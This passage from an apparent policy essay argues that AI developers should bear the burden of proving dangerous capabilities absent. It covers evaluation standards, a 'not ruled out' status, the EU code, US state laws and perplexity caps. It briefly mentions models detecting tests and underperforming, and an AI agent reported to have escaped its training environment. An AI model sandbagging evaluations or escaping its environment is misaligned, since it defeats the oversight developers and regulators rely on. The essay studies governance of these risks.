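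But proxies go out of date. Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* includes a statement by the chairs who led drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act. They had assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. They asked the European Commission for a quick way for developers to contest the presumption.

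### Objections to putting it on developers

A developer can meet the burden of proving absence without being certain, because the cost rule requires only that the probability of the capability being present is below a stated number. The familiar objection that nobody can prove a negative holds only if proof means certainty. Officials likewise certified Africa free of wild polio on evidence that could have turned out to be wrong.

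A developer could realistically meet a standard of nine to one, but at a thousand to one the objection is nearly right about any claim that rests only on tests that did not find the capability. A general-purpose model would then keep its safeguards unless the developer had other evidence, such as a well-documented filter on the training data. Announcing this in advance would be more honest than describing the tests as something the model might pass.

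Another objection is that every model would stay under suspicion, which would make the label uninformative. One round of Taylor and colleagues' game, in which the auditors suspected all three honest models, shows how this could happen. Starting probabilities partly address the problem by exempting most models from the beginning. Developers can also compare a new model with one that they have already assessed. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) excuses developers from publishing summaries of their risk reports for models it calls "similarly safe or safer". Comparison saves a lot of work, but if the older model has a capability that nobody found, the new one will probably have it too and be cleared by mistake.

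The most practical objection is that needless safeguards get in the way of useful work. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses will also block some vaccine researchers, and a company that pauses can lose its lead. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped the environment it was training in. It did so "at a real competitive cost", according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Documenting everything in advance also takes staff time, which small companies can least spare, and the EU's code lets them comply in a simplified way.

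The rule already includes these costs as c. When c is larger, a developer may lift a safeguard at a higher probability of presence. The objection is therefore a good argument against safeguards with a high c when that probability is low, but not against requiring evidence. Developers can also reduce c. The recitals of the EU's code encourage methods that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities, and a developer could give identified researchers access that it denies to everyone else. As c falls, the case for keeping the safeguard gets stronger, because keeping it unnecessarily does less harm.

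### A status for capabilities that nobody has ruled out

If a developer can show neither presence nor absence, it needs something to call the result. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" served this purpose for 25 days in August 2026. A formal status of "not ruled out" would resemble IUCN's Possibly Extinct tag in keeping protections in place while doubt remains. For an invented model, the entry might look like this:

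- **Capability:** helping a person with an undergraduate science degree to grow a dangerous virus, using web search and up to $1,000 of computing
- **Probability of presence:** 20%, with a plausible range of 8% to 40%
- **Safeguards:** a filter on virology questions, monitoring of accounts, and no public download of the model
- **Expiry:** in four months, or as soon as the model gets a new tool
- **Evidence that would lift it:** a failed search by a method that reveals the capability in at least 90% of comparable models known to have it, and a separate reason to expect absence
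- **Evidence that would confirm it:** one complete protocol that independent virologists judge to be workable

The evidence for lifting the status has to be specific, or the developer and its critics will argue about it afterwards. The developer can also check in advance whether that evidence would be enough. A 20% chance that the capability is present means odds of one to four. The failed search divides those odds by about ten, which lowers the probability to about 2.4%. If the separate evidence is independent and just as strong, the probability falls to about 0.25%. That would justify lifting any safeguard for which C is less than 400 times c. If C is a thousand times c, the developer would need more evidence, and it should say so in the entry instead of letting people believe that two good results will settle the matter.

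If the safeguards lapsed on the expiry date, the developer could get rid of them by doing nothing. It seems better for only the probability to expire. The developer would then have to test again, and the safeguards would stay on until it did.

Awkward cases could stay in this status for years. The Christmas Island shrew was tagged as Possibly Extinct for nine years, and OpenAI has treated successive models as High in biology, as a precaution, since 2025. Keeping a low-burden safeguard in place too long does little harm. A greater worry is that a developer might say "not ruled out" about a capability it thinks the model probably has, which may lead the public and regulators to expect less of the developer. Publishing the probability would make this harder to do. IUCN changes its label at a probability of one half, and AI developers could do the same by writing "probably present" above that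 point.

Who can change the entry also matters a great deal, because the conditions don't bind the developer if it can rewrite them after seeing the results.

### What the law requires

The EU's code comes closest to a legal duty to search well for dangerous capabilities. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign it must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. The methods must minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model, and match what likely attackers could do. Examples include changing the computing budget, adding tools and training the model further.

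Under the code's glossary, a model is deceptive if it detects a test and underperforms, so the code covers sandbagging. The code also lists ways to show that results are sound, including large enough samples, adequate statistical power, and repeated tests under different conditions. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that published evaluations lacked adequate statistical power. However, the listed methods are only examples, and a developer could presumably choose others.

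The code sets no minimum detection probability for tests. It defines one kind of security threat more precisely, as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. If it described the attacker that testers have to match just as concretely, they would know how large a budget to use.

The code puts most of the burden of proof on the developer. A company has to assess the risks fully before putting a model on the market. It will often have to use state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one is enough for the risk to be "conclusively ruled out". That phrase governs the choice of method, although it sounds stricter than the IUCN's "no reasonable doubt". The company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, which it has to describe and justify. It must keep detailed records of its evaluations for at least ten years and give them to the EU's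 AI Office on request, while the public gets at most a summary.

California, New York and Illinois rely more on disclosure. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for violating it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Developers in California and New York also have to describe how they use third parties to assess risks, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this "a self-described policy commitment".

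Illinois went further in 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments before or when it releases a new model. The summary must include the results and the extent to which outsiders took part. From 2028, the developer must also pay for an independent audit every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work.

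But the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and followed its own framework. The law firm Akerman points out that the Illinois act does not, on its face, let the state say which models are good or bad. So if a developer's framework accepted a weak search as evidence that a capability is absent, the developer could probably pass the audit by carrying out that search.

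This is a serious limitation, because the frameworks are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored those of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. Without that definition, outsiders can't work out a company's ratio of C to c, or whether that ratio has changed.

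Illinois's law makes changes to a developer's safety framework easier to see. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that a developer must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). That could conceivably apply to a developer that wrote that a model "does not reach" a threshold after only a poor search, though the exception would protect a developer that believed its own tests. Fines in both Illinois and New York are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is small compared with the cost of delaying a major model.

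### Who checks the evidence

If developers bear the burden of proof, someone else needs to decide whether they have met it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from the evaluation group METR access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

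OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research calls its part a pilot. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

People inside the company could check things that a published report can't show, such as how many elicitation methods the testers tried and abandoned. They could also run the developer's tests on an internal model known to have the capability and report how often the tests find it. However, these announcements don't assign them either task, and a developer that has a say in the scope can leave out the capability it is least sure about.

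The EU's code defines an independent external evaluator fairly strictly, as a person or firm that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches conclusions free from its control. Whether an embedded assessor would qualify probably depends on who pays the assessor and what the contract says.

### A limit on general capability

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a rule that would put the burden of proof on developers even if no one had found a particular capability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

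Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed this a week earlier and published the company's scores. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

Perplexity is attractive to anyone worried that tests will miss a dangerous capability, because a developer whose model crossed a perplexity limit would have to show adequate safeguards even if every such test had found nothing. Developers measure perplexity on the raw model, before the later training that teaches it to answer questions and carry out tasks. They do not have to guess which prompt or tool would bring out the best performance, and a model at that stage is probably less able to detect a test and underperform.

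Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's scores on the same measure, offered to collaborate, and called the measure an excellent research tool. But Kaplan argued that, as the basis for a limit, it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, in which a model learns from rewards.

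The evidence supports Kaplan's first point. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, predicted text about equally well but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that among models anyone can download, capability scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as those of the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If that also held for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would, especially if a cap led companies to put all their effort into the later stages.

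Perplexity could reasonably trigger a presumption that a model has dangerous capabilities, as computing power does in the EU, but it would be a poor reason to presume that a model lacks them. A model just under the limit could gain a capability through later training while its official score stayed the same, and a developer that had stopped testing because of that score would not notice.

The proposal also leaves out most of what would make the burden enforceable. Constantin points out that it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen if one didn't. OpenAI still has a good argument for a shared rule, which is that cautious companies shouldn't fall behind. A company that keeps safeguards on when its rivals don't may lose customers to them. If all of them have to meet the same standard, that part of c largely disappears, and each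 can wait for stronger evidence before it declares a capability absent.
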